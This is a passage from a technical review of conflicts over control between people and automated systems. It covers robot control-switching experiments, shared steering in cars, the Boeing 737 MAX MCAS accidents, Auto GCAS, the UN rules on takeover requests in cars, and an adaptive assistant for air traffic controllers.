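Researchers have far more data on mental workload than on conflict, but measures of workload also often disagree. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had 150 people watch for threats and changes in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. They recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity, gaze and workload ratings. The individual measures were reliable, and several distinguished between tasks with different demands. But the researchers found no general workload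 factor, a single underlying quantity that would make all the measures rise and fall together.

A physiological measure can respond to a mental task without agreeing with people's own ratings of their workload. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, skin conductance clearly rose when people began a mental task, but those with the largest rise were not significantly more likely to report a high workload. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* compared skin conductance with six workload ratings in four conditions. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and none was significant.

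Ratings don't reliably predict performance either. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists ten performance results from demanding tasks, with samples of 101 to 342 people. Higher overall workload ratings correlated significantly with worse performance in only four, while people's ratings of their own performance correlated significantly with the results in seven. Asking about the specific thing being studied seems to work better than asking about workload in general, and the same may be true for measuring conflict.

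### Four explanations for weak agreement

**Noise.** If two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them will be weaker than the true relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability is how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it under the same conditions. Two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5, and at 0.8 if each had a reliability of 0.8. The noise that lowers reliability therefore can't easily explain near-zero correlations between reliable measures.

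A measure can also be consistently wrong. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*, a review, gives the example of a squatting posture that raises heart rate, which can be mistaken for a sign of mental workload. In conflict research, physical effort could also create false agreement between the human and machine measures. A driver who fights a stiff wheel for a minute will apply high torque and have a faster heartbeat even if she is calm.

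People also differ in which signals respond to workload. A hard task may strongly affect one person's heart and another's brain rhythms, so any single signal will correlate poorly with workload across a group. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, therefore identified the signals that changed in each person between an easy and a hard task. Their software combined only those signals and turned on an audible alert for changes on a map when that person's workload seemed high.

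The alert improved performance more when high workload triggered it than when the system imposed it. But the imposed alert went to people who had not triggered it in the first ten minutes, who may have been coping well already and had less to gain. Giving some of the overloaded people no alert, or a randomly timed one, would have been a fairer test of the individual models.

Torque readings change within milliseconds, but a questionnaire rating covers a whole run. Matthews and colleagues (2019) point out that people assemble these ratings from memory, and that peaks in workload can influence them disproportionately. Two runs with the same average conflict could therefore get very different ratings if one included a few frightening seconds. This probably explains some of the weak results in the driving study, though nobody has yet reanalysed them event by event.

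Two measures may disagree because they track different things. Matthews and colleagues doubt that even perfect instruments would make ratings, bodily responses and performance interchangeable, because a person's judgement of her own state isn't a direct reading of her brain activity. Measures of conflict seem even more likely to track different things, since opposing torques, surprise, effort and resentment can each occur without the others.

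Sometimes two measures disagree because a change in the task moves them in opposite directions or changes how they are related. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' scores fell steadily as the game got harder, but their pupils were widest at medium difficulty. Pupil size and score therefore moved in opposite directions from easy to medium, then fell together from medium to hard. A single correlation across all levels could be close to zero and hide both relationships.

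The best candidate for conflict is the exploratory result under shared steering, where pushing against the car may have made drivers feel more in control but less understood. If the result holds up, no single number will match both feelings, even with better recording.

Noise and mismatched time scales almost certainly weaken the correlations, but the workload research makes it unlikely that they are the whole explanation. The most plausible main reason seems to be that the human and machine measures capture different constructs. For conflict, the evidence is too thin to say much more, partly because most studies report only averages for each condition or trial.

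### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would contain many short events instead of a few long trials. A driver could steer through a series of bends in a simulator along a line agreed beforehand. The researchers would independently vary whether the car aims for the same line and how stiff the steering wheel is. This would separate effort from disagreement, because a stiff wheel takes effort to turn even when the driver and car aim for the same line, and a light wheel takes little effort even when they aim for different ones.

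Each driver would meet every combination about ten times in random order, with enough time between bends for slow signals to settle. The researchers would record torque, heart activity and gaze on one clock. After a random half of the bends, they would ask the driver whether the car had been trying to do what she wanted and whether she had felt in control. Comparing bends with and without questions would show whether asking changes how people drive.

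| Reason for weak agreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Noise | Averaging repeats of the same kind of bend makes the correlation stronger |
| Time scales | Allowing for a delay, or using peaks instead of averages, makes it stronger |
| Different constructs | Neither helps much; for example, heart rate follows the stiffness of the wheel and feeling understood follows the car's line |
| Real dissociation | The same change raises one measure and lowers another, and does so again with new drivers |

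More than one of these could be true. The analysis should subtract each driver's average from her measures, so that drivers who habitually push don't affect the within-person comparison, and it should let the slope vary between drivers. The researchers would also need to choose a few predictions in advance.

In some of the bends, the car should be right to choose a different line, such as when it has detected an obstacle that the driver can't see yet. She would push against the car just as hard at first. Her rating a few seconds later, once the obstacle comes into view, would show whether people still feel opposed by a machine that turns out to have helped them.

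## What can a system do once it detects a conflict?

Detecting a conflict does not reveal which agent is right. In the battery example, the operator is right to carry on if the robot has ten minutes of charge left, but not if it has five. The remedies differ in which agent gives way and what is lost when it does.

| Remedy | Who gives way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Always the same agent | The system ignores that agent even when it is right |
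| Consent before each transfer | Nobody, until both agree or time runs out | Delay, and someone has to answer |
| Negotiation | Whoever stops holding out first | Delay and attention |
| Ranked rules | Whoever the first matching rule names | A misread situation triggers the wrong rule |
| Softer machine resistance | The machine, by degrees | The machine is weaker when it is right |
| Changing the display | The person, if the new information persuades her | She loses her view for a few seconds |

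Replanning, one of Tessier and Dehais's remedies, can sometimes resolve a conflict without either the human or the machine giving way. With ten minutes of charge left, software that knew how long the identification would take could postpone the trip home.

### Fixed priority

*Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) describes how Mercier and colleagues settled conflicts by priority. Their controller gives a disputed resource, such as the robot's wheels, to the agent the designers ranked higher for that task. This is quick and predictable. But an operator with priority can strand the robot when it has five minutes of charge left, and if a safety procedure has priority, the robot abandons the target needlessly with ten minutes left.

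In a driving experiment by Rothfuß, thirty-three people sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a grid of streets. Before each intersection, driver and car had nine seconds to agree on a direction. The driver could see the traffic at the next intersection but not beyond it. The car had traffic data for the whole grid, but its data for the next intersection were sometimes wrong.

Each driver tried four designs. The driver had priority in one and the car in another. In the remaining two, the car kept to its own choice for a while and could then switch to the driver's. One used a model of negotiation, and the other a "war of attrition", a game in which each side's penalty for holding out grows over time. If time ran out, the car followed the driver's choice in the negotiation design and its own in the war of attrition.

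Both designs in which the car could concede led to significantly less extra travel time than either fixed priority. Drivers also found them more satisfying, reliable and intuitive. Travel times under negotiation and attrition did not differ significantly, so who won when time ran out seems to have mattered little. The thesis contradicts itself on whether the two fixed priorities differed, stating in the text that they did not but giving p = 0.042 in a table.

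One likely reason for the improvement is that the car's resistance gives the driver information. A car that always yields immediately can still display its recommended direction, but the driver cannot tell whether going another way would add four seconds or forty to the trip. She can get some sense of the delay if the car yields quickly when it would be small and slowly when it would be large.

The experiment favoured cooperation because Rothfuß arranged the traffic so that neither side was always right. If one agent is always better informed, giving it priority has no drawback. The drivers also saw how much time they had lost after every intersection, so their satisfaction may partly reflect their scores. They rated driver priority as more transparent than either design in which the car could concede, presumably because they always knew whose choice would win.

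### Asking for consent

Under a consent rule, control stays where it is until the other agent agrees to a transfer. Rothfuß describes a 2017 scheme by Owan and colleagues that sets time limits for reaching consent and falls back on predefined priorities if the agents don't agree in time.

Asking for consent keeps the software from mistaking a deliberate pause for neglect only if the operator replies. If she doesn't, the outcome depends on the system's default. Suppose the software asks to take over a robot that is standing still. If silence counts as a yes, a neglected robot starts moving again, but an operator who misses the question while reading a hazard sign loses control. If silence counts as a no, she keeps control, but a neglected robot stays idle.

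Requiring consent also gives each agent a veto, which is a problem if the agent that refuses is wrong. In their 2019 paper, Chiou and colleagues suggested replacing the "aggressive override" of EMICS with negotiation. An operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. They also wanted the software to explain its reasons for a switch, which might help an operator decide whether to resist.

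### Negotiating against a countdown

Rothfuß and the Birmingham researchers built such a system, the Negotiation-Enabled Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (NEMICS). It keeps the EMICS measure of progress but adds a negotiation before a disputed switch. Each side can offer either joystick control or autonomy. The operator makes her offer by pressing one of two buttons, and the screen shows both sides' choices and the time left. Either side can start a negotiation, and either can accept the other's offer before the four-second deadline.

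The software's preference depends on g, the motion error rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

value of the current level = 1 − g

value of the other level = 0.8

It therefore favors staying at the current level when g is below 0.2 and switching when g is above 0.2. The constant 0.8 is a simplification, because it is difficult to predict how well the other level would work. As a result, the software uses the same expected improvement from a switch whether or not the operator is busy or the laser is failing.

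The software starts by offering the level it values more. It then lowers its target as time passes:

target = 1 − (t/T)^(1/ε)

Here t is the time since the negotiation began, T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. The software gives in once the target has fallen by more than d, the difference between the two values. Rearranging the formula gives the moment at which this happens:

t = T · d^ε

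One sentence in the thesis reverses the condition, which would make the software yield immediately and resist later, but the surrounding explanation supports the formula above.

Suppose the operator has the joystick, the software wants autonomy and she keeps refusing. With a four-second deadline, the software gives in after these times:

| Motion error (g) | Difference in value (d) | Late conceder (ε = 0.5) | Steady conceder (ε = 1) | Early conceder (ε = 2) |
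|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 s | 1.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 s | 3.2 s | 2.6 s |

Since d is never more than 0.8, the software always yields to the operator before the deadline. In effect, the operator has priority if she persists for a few seconds, even when she is wrong about the battery.

The software also takes longest to concede when the robot is making no progress, even if the operator has stopped to read a hazard sign. Unlike EMICS, NEMICS doesn't take control from her, but the error persists while she reads, so she may have to refuse more than once.

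### The test of NEMICS

Ten experienced robot operators each drove a simulated rescue robot once with EMICS and once with NEMICS, in varying order. On the way to the destination, they had to inspect two victims and approach three red balls near each one. The software registered these detours as poor progress. Elsewhere on the route, operators had a reason to take over during 15 seconds of laser noise, and the software had a reason to take over while operators did mental arithmetic for 15 seconds.

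| Average per run | EMICS | NEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 238.4 | 231.4 |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts (EMICS) or successful negotiations (NEMICS) | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Perceived workload | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Rothfuß summarizes the results using only averages and spreads because the sample was small, but the thesis also lists each person's results. Seven of the ten had fewer collisions with NEMICS and nobody had more, which gives p = 0.016 in a sign test. Paired t-tests give p-values of about 0.15 for time and 0.08 for workload. The safety benefit is therefore reasonably convincing despite the small sample, but the benefits for time and workload are uncertain.

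Twelve of the 18 collisions with EMICS happened during conflicts, whereas only one of the eight with NEMICS happened during negotiations. The operator's camera showed some boxes near the victims that the robot's laser could not detect, so when EMICS took over there, it could drive into a box the operator had been avoiding.

The third row compares overrides with negotiated switches that would otherwise have been overrides, so it does not show that NEMICS reduced disagreement by 18%. People and software still disagreed roughly seven times per run, but they settled these disagreements without taking the controls from each other.

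Eight people found EMICS more intrusive than NEMICS, and one found the opposite. Five found NEMICS more intuitive, and four found EMICS more intuitive. At least four wanted control as soon as they asked for it, without a negotiation. One wanted the robot to understand that they were looking for the balls, so that they wouldn't have to state their choice repeatedly. Another warned that "tunnel vision" could make an operator miss a negotiation.

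The operators were right in both planned conflicts, because the balls were part of their task and the software had no information about them. In the areas with laser noise and arithmetic, Rothfuß expected the handicapped side not to resist. The experiment therefore doesn't show what is lost under NEMICS when an operator keeps refusing a switch she needs.

The countdown also has drawbacks. Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann point out in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories* that negotiation theory uses deadlines to force agreement, but not every technical task has a natural deadline. Their application is a robot that accompanies patients to examination rooms. In NEMICS, the deadline was a compromise of two seconds per option, instead of the three the thesis otherwise recommends, because there were only two simple buttons. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s covers 1.6 metres in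 the four seconds allowed for two options, so negotiation is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

The fuller model that Rothfuß used in the driving experiment also estimates how quickly the person tends to concede. It starts with a list of possible concession rates, treats them as equally likely, and rules out those that don't fit the timing of the person's offers. The absence of a new offer also helps narrow the list, because someone who concedes early would already have made one. This could shorten negotiations, but it could also lead the software to hold out against someone who usually gives in, even when that person is right.

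### Ranking the rules

HierEMICS, a hierarchical framework by Panagopoulos and colleagues, is designed to avoid the dispute altogether. EMICS chooses the decision with the strongest support from its fuzzy rules. HierEMICS instead ranks seven rules by importance, checks them from the top, and follows the first one that applies.

Rules 1 to 3 concern the operator's attention. Rule 4 uses the goal the software infers for her and leaves her in control if she seems to be exploring. The rule that would take control from her for poor progress comes later.

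The order of the rules determines whether the operator who has stopped at a hazard sign keeps control. The robot isn't moving toward its own destination, so the motion error is large and the lower rule would switch to autonomy. But she is paying attention, so the attention rules don't apply, and the software has inferred that she is heading for the sign. Rule 4 therefore applies first, and she keeps the joystick. If she had been driving toward the robot's destination and got stuck, rule 4 would not have applied, and the lower rule could have switched to autonomy.

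The order can also fail if she turns away from the screen to mark the sign on a paper floor plan. If the software treats a turned head as inattention, as the group's webcam system did in 2021, an attention rule can apply before rule 4 is checked. The robot would then drive off while she is still exploring. Moving rule 4 to the top would prevent this, but it would also leave a robot idle if its operator had been exploring when an emergency distracted her.

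Rule 4 makes the software yield to the operator, which does harm when the software was right. An operator who is lost may drive toward a doorway as purposefully as one who wants to inspect the room behind it. If the software infers that the doorway is her goal, it will let her continue.

In a 13-person trial, average collisions per run fell from 1.23 with EMICS (16 in 13 runs) to 0.23 with HierEMICS (3 in 13 runs). The paper reports p = 0.23 for this difference, but its test statistic, Z = −2.266, implies a p of about 0.023. The printed value is probably missing a zero, which would make the difference significant at the usual threshold. Completion time did not differ significantly, so the main benefit was safety rather than speed, as with NEMICS.

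Panagopoulos and colleagues also conclude that HierEMICS reduced conflicts for control. Both the experimenters and the participants reported the conflicts they noticed. Even if both averages fell, the two groups may have noticed different events or disagreed about which runs were the worst. A run-by-run comparison is needed to find out whether an observer recognises the conflicts that an operator feels.

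### Pushing back less firmly

When person and machine share a steering wheel, the machine can give way gradually. Lane-keeping motors often behave like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle the machine wants. The driver's arms also act like a spring, which she can stiffen by tensing her muscles. If the wheel is at rest and the road exerts no torque on it, its angle is a weighted average:

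wheel angle = (K_H · driver's angle + K_A · machine's angle) / (K_H + K_A)

K_H is the stiffness of the driver's arms and K_A is the stiffness of the machine's spring.

Suppose the driver and the machine both detect an obstacle, but the driver aims for a steering angle of 10 degrees to the right and the machine for 10 degrees to the left. If both have a stiffness of 1 Nm per radian, the wheel stays in the middle and the car heads straight for the obstacle. If the machine lowers its stiffness to 0.25 Nm per radian, the wheel turns 6 degrees to the right, and the torque each applies against the other falls from 0.17 to 0.07 Nm. The machine's goal stays the same, unlike in the goal yielding described earlier, so it can resume steering left by raising its stiffness again.

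In *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020) have the machine set its stiffness and damping to minimise the sum of two penalties over the next 20 steps, or two seconds. One penalty grows with the difference between the driver's torque and the machine's, and the other with the difference between their combined torque and the minimum needed for a safe manoeuvre.

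In the simulations, the machine became less stiff when it and the driver wanted to steer in opposite directions, and the wheel turned instead of staying near the centre. When they wanted to steer in the same direction, the machine roughly matched the driver's stiffness, so a driver who relaxes her arms because she trusts the car would get less help from it. The minimum torque keeps both from letting go, but raising it also made them push harder against each other.

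However, the safety penalty depends only on the size of the combined torque, not its direction, so a firm turn toward an oncoming car satisfies it as well as a firm turn away. The formula therefore doesn't stop the machine from yielding even when it is right about which way to turn.

*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) lets authority shift in either direction between driver and machine. Its formula penalises the distance between the wheel's angle and each agent's target angle, as well as the torque between the two agents. In "autopilot" mode, the machine lowers its stiffness to give the driver more control. In "active safety" mode, it raises its stiffness if the driver's steering is too weak to avoid an obstacle. This covers cases where the machine is right, but only if something selects the correct mode.

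Both papers tested their controllers only in simulation. Izadi and colleagues also assume the machine has the driver's intended angle and the stiffness of the driver's arms. For later experiments, they planned to estimate stiffness from grip force and have people follow a path agreed in advance. An agreed path would make the driver's intention easy to work out, but on a real road that intention is the main thing in dispute.

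### Changing what the operator sees

None of these remedies helps an operator understand why the robot is driving away. In the battery experiment, nine of 13 operators showed perseveration and missed all three changes on the screen. They would probably have missed another alarm too, because it adds information that a person absorbed in the video doesn't look at.

Tessier and Dehais describe a "cognitive countermeasure", in which the interface briefly removes what the operator is staring at and shows the missing information in its place. In a second experiment with 11 people, the video disappeared for four seconds when the battery failed, and a message announced the failure and the robot's return to base. Nine of the 11 immediately let the robot return. A recording of one operator shows her gaze moving to the battery icon within a second.

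In the earlier experiment, only four of 13 had let the robot go. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p of about 0.02 for the difference. But the researchers ran the experiments separately, without randomly assigning people to them, so differences between the groups may have contributed. The result also doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the video and how much from the large, explicit message. A group that saw the same message beside the video would have shown whether removing the video was necessary. There is some reason to think it was, because some operators in *Affective Shared Autonomy* missed an on-screen message while concentrating on the camera view.

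The other two participants said they had understood the conflict but thought they had enough time to continue. An advantage of the remedy is that it leaves authority with the operator. If she was right about the battery, she loses four seconds before carrying on, and if she was wrong, she gets the information she needs to change her mind, although she may still choose badly.

Hiding the video is riskier when the operator is steering through a narrow gap or watching a victim, so the system needs to detect when she has stopped taking in other information. Tessier and Dehais tried to do this by combining gaze and heart data into a three-level alert. For one operator who persisted, the alert rose to its highest level and stayed there. But for another, who later noticed the warning and understood the conflict, it also reached the highest level while she was driving manually, before the battery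 failed. A system that blanked the screen on that alert alone would have interrupted her concentration when there was nothing to warn her about.

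## Who has the final say in aircraft and cars?

Software that stops each time a person overrides it can still take control from that person if it restarts a few seconds later. The Boeing 737 MAX had such software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, or disable it for the rest of the flight with either of two switches behind the thrust levers. Although pilots had the final say, 346 people died in two crashes in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

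### One sensor and a five-second wait

The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which went into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second-by-second account.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser, which pilots call trimming, changes how hard they have to push or pull on the control column to hold the nose steady. An electric motor tilts it on command from the pilots' switches or from software. A gauge shows the stabiliser's position in units, and a lower number means more nose-down.

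Boeing added MCAS to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, then tilted it back once the angle had fallen.

The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On flight 610 it relied on the left one, which at one point read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. The result was a loop:

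1. The left sensor reads too high, so MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down.
2. The captain presses his trim switch, which stops MCAS and tilts the stabiliser back.
3. He releases the switch, and a five-second wait begins.
4. The sensor still reads too high, so MCAS starts again.

The designers had assumed that pilots would always trim all the way back to neutral, so that each new command would start from a safe position.

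MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. Early in the flight, the crew extended them for more than two minutes, then retracted them with no discussion on the cockpit recording. MCAS started in the same second that the flaps were fully up. Over the next five minutes or so, it ran 21 times, for one to seven seconds each, and the crew reversed it every time. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading out a checklist and answering air traffic control.

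The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records no mention of the trim in that exchange.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS nose-down | Pilot's nose-up response | Trim recorded (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:26:00 | 7 s | Captain, 6 s | 5.6 |
| 23:30:18 | 6 s | Captain, 9 s | 5.5 |
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | First officer, 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | First officer, 1 s and then 4 s | 3.4 |
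| 23:31:27 | 8 s | First officer, 2 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | First officer, 2 s | 0.3 |

The first officer used the same switch as the captain but held it for less time, so each round left the nose lower. By the last full round he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kg). The recording ended at 23:31:54.

### The signals that MCAS ignored

This was a conflict for control in the strict sense of repeated mutual overriding, and the aircraft's own data showed it in several ways.

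The two angle sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees. Comparing their readings would have given good reason not to move the stabiliser based on either one, although it would not have shown which sensor was wrong.

The pilots were also pulling against the trim. On every earlier 737, pulling the column back cuts off nose-down trim, so the aircraft already had a detector for this kind of opposition. MCAS made the controls feel heavier by trimming nose-down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the detector while MCAS was active.

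The clearest signal was the number of reversals, which the robot measure discussed earlier would have detected immediately, since it counts only switches that undo the other agent's last one. If MCAS had shut itself off after three reversals within a minute, it would have stopped at 23:26:06, almost six minutes before the crash. Such a rule could also shut MCAS off when the angle really was too high and the pilot was wrong to trim up. But that seems a much smaller risk than leaving MCAS on, because MCAS was meant to improve handling and the aircraft had a separate stall warning.

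A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. The first officer found the aircraft "too heavy to hold back", and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that it was diving. The captain cut the power to the trim motor, later restored it, and cut it again when the nose dropped. The crew trimmed by hand for most of the 90-minute flight.

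The captain's written report, however, left out the runaway trim and his use of the cutout switches, and someone returned the switches to normal after landing. The crew of flight 610 therefore had to diagnose the fault themselves, and they were working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

### The second crash

A manual override that works at one speed may be physically impossible to use at another. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The crew had cut the power to the trim motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. Electric trim later became active again, and the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

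Investigators still disagree about parts of this accident. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report focuses solely on the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. The American NTSB agrees that wrong sensor values made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but it found that an impact, most likely with a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane. It also objects that Boeing had informed every operator of the aircraft about MCAS four months before the crash. This matters for the question of authority because it means that knowing about the software was not enough to save the aircraft.

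The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always counter it with the control column alone.

### A takeover at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, also takes control without the pilot's approval. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency pull-up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control within seconds, as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

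In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 dived while his instructor radioed him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. A system that needed the pilot's consent could not have done this unless it treated no response as consent. By the early 2020s the Air Force and Auto GCAS's developers credited it with saving about a dozen aircraft. Counting a save requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done, though there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a dive.

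The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. It meets the second requirement by acting late.

Suppose fighter pilots in low dives start to pull up an average of three seconds before the last safe moment, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one second. Software that takes over three seconds before that moment would interrupt half of all dives. If it waits until one second before, it would interrupt about 2%, and most of those pilots would probably be in real trouble. Almost no pilot still heading for the ground at that point wants to be, so the takeover would hardly ever conflict with the pilot's goals.

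Waiting leaves less margin for an error in the map or the predicted path. However, a needless pull-up is usually harmless, whereas a needless push-down close to the ground can be fatal. Auto GCAS is therefore easier to trust with a takeover than MCAS was.

It also helps that the manoeuvre is brief and predictable. It is always the same, and marks on the pilot's display move together as it approaches, so the pilot can see it coming and pull up first. Afterwards the system returns control to the pilot, who decides where to fly next.

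Keeping an automatic intervention short is not enough by itself. Each MCAS command on flight 610 also ended within seconds, but the commands could come at any height, no display alerted the crew to them, and they kept recurring.

### How a car hands back control

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car on a motorway can usually slow down and stop, so its designers can have the system prompt the driver before it acts. Two United Nations regulations set the rules in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States.

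UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. An amendment has since allowed them to start some motorway manoeuvres themselves. The driver remains responsible throughout, so there is no formal handover, but the car must check that she is still taking part. If she looks away from the road for about five seconds, it must warn her, and the warnings become more insistent if she doesn't respond. If she still does nothing, the car treats her as unavailable and brings itself to a stop. A driver who repeatedly lets this happen loses the use of the system until she restarts the car.

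UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives and the driver may turn her attention elsewhere. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must stay in her seat with her belt on. The car must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she could take over, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls.

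When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger |
| From 10 s | If nobody has responded, starts to slow down with its hazard lights on |
| Afterwards | Comes to a stop |

A severe fault or an imminent collision can shorten this sequence. Otherwise, the car normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and about 160 more while braking at that rate. If the driver never responds, the car therefore travels more than half a kilometre after the request, and it has to be able to drive safely for that whole distance.

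The driver can take back control by steering or braking, without waiting for a request. The one exception is that the car may weaken or block her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The car then briefly has the final say, for much the same reason as Auto GCAS does.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Most drivers need only put their hands back on the wheel to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a display. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at another task.

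Many of those studies put the driver in an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers respond at their own pace to non-urgent takeover requests. Their response times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Under the UN rule, the car would have started to slow down before the slowest driver had responded. Slowing down is safe for the driver if the road behind is clear, but a car stopping in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

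Drivers may also take the wheel before they can drive well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. If a regulation tests only whether the driver has responded, the car can hand full control to someone whose driving ability is reduced for the next half minute.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where drivers generally expect to have to take over sooner or later. Someone who has commuted for a year without being asked to take over might well be slower to respond.

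The car also issues takeover requests only for problems it detects. In the steering-conflict study by George and colleagues, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning the driver, and only a driver who was already watching could prevent the crash. Regulation No. 171 depends on such a driver, so it sets strict rules about where she looks. But she can watch the road while thinking about something else, and a camera cannot reliably detect that.

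### CODA: handing flights to an assistant

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and they also do a good deal of routine work, such as assigning standard arrival routes and passing on information. The European research project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) wants software to take over some of the routine work when a controller is busy or tired. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its rules for delegation:

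| Mode | Who starts a delegation | What happens if the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The controller | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | The assistant proposes it | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | The assistant takes the task and notifies her | The assistant keeps the task |

The assistant may never take over keeping aircraft apart. For example, it may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to prevent two aircraft from getting too close. The same instruction can therefore be delegated at one moment but not at another.

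To choose a mode, CODA rates traffic, routine tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and a short time ahead. For the mental state, a high rating means that she needs more support. Each of the three gets a score:

score = weight for now × current level + weight for later × predicted level

The highest of the three scores then determines the mode. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the assistant starts to propose delegations at 2.3 and stops at 1.8. Medium traffic with a forecast of high traffic scores 2.4, so the proposals begin. If the forecast drops to medium, the score falls to 2.0 and the mode stays the same. If the forecast drops to low, the score falls to 1.6 and the proposals end. The gap between the thresholds and a minimum time before each change are meant to prevent the flickering between modes that occurred in the simple threshold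 version of EMICS.

The published rules have two flaws. Because the highest score decides, an exhausted controller with an almost empty sector could trigger the strongest mode, although elsewhere in the paper Veyrié and colleagues intend her mental state to count only when traffic or tasks are also demanding. The rules also return the system from Proactive-Light to Manual whenever the estimate of her mental state becomes unreliable, but traffic alone can switch it back. In a busy sector with a faulty sensor, CODA would keep switching between the two modes. Both flaws are easy to fix, and the researchers present the rules as a design rather than a finished product.

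Eight experienced controllers and other participants commented on the design in three workshops. In Proactive-Strong, the controller at first had five seconds to veto a delegation. Those who reviewed the final version called this "much too short" and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. Five seconds is half the time a driver gets under Regulation No. 157, and a controller may be in the middle of a radio call. The reviewers also wanted controllers to be able to reclaim a task at any time until the assistant had started on it.

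### CODA's test with four controllers

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers handled realistic traffic that built up gradually, eased off or came in two sudden peaks. The prototype handed over whole flights instead of single tasks. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each transfer, while at the high level the software assigned flights itself and the controller could take them back.

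Stress and fatigue fell, and vigilance and situational awareness improved. There were fewer conflicts (aircraft coming too close to each other) at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, although the CODA project's own news page lists it among the improvements.

Bonelli attributes the lack of change partly to unfamiliarity and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft the software was handling. If Bonelli is right about monitoring, practice will not remove that need. A controller who can take a flight back at any time has to keep watching it to know when she should, so having the final say requires continuous attention.

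Only four people took part, so neither the improvements nor the lack of one is a firm finding. The forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. This is a weakness in a system meant to act before the controller is in difficulty.

### STAR-SKY: recommending a takeover to a pilot

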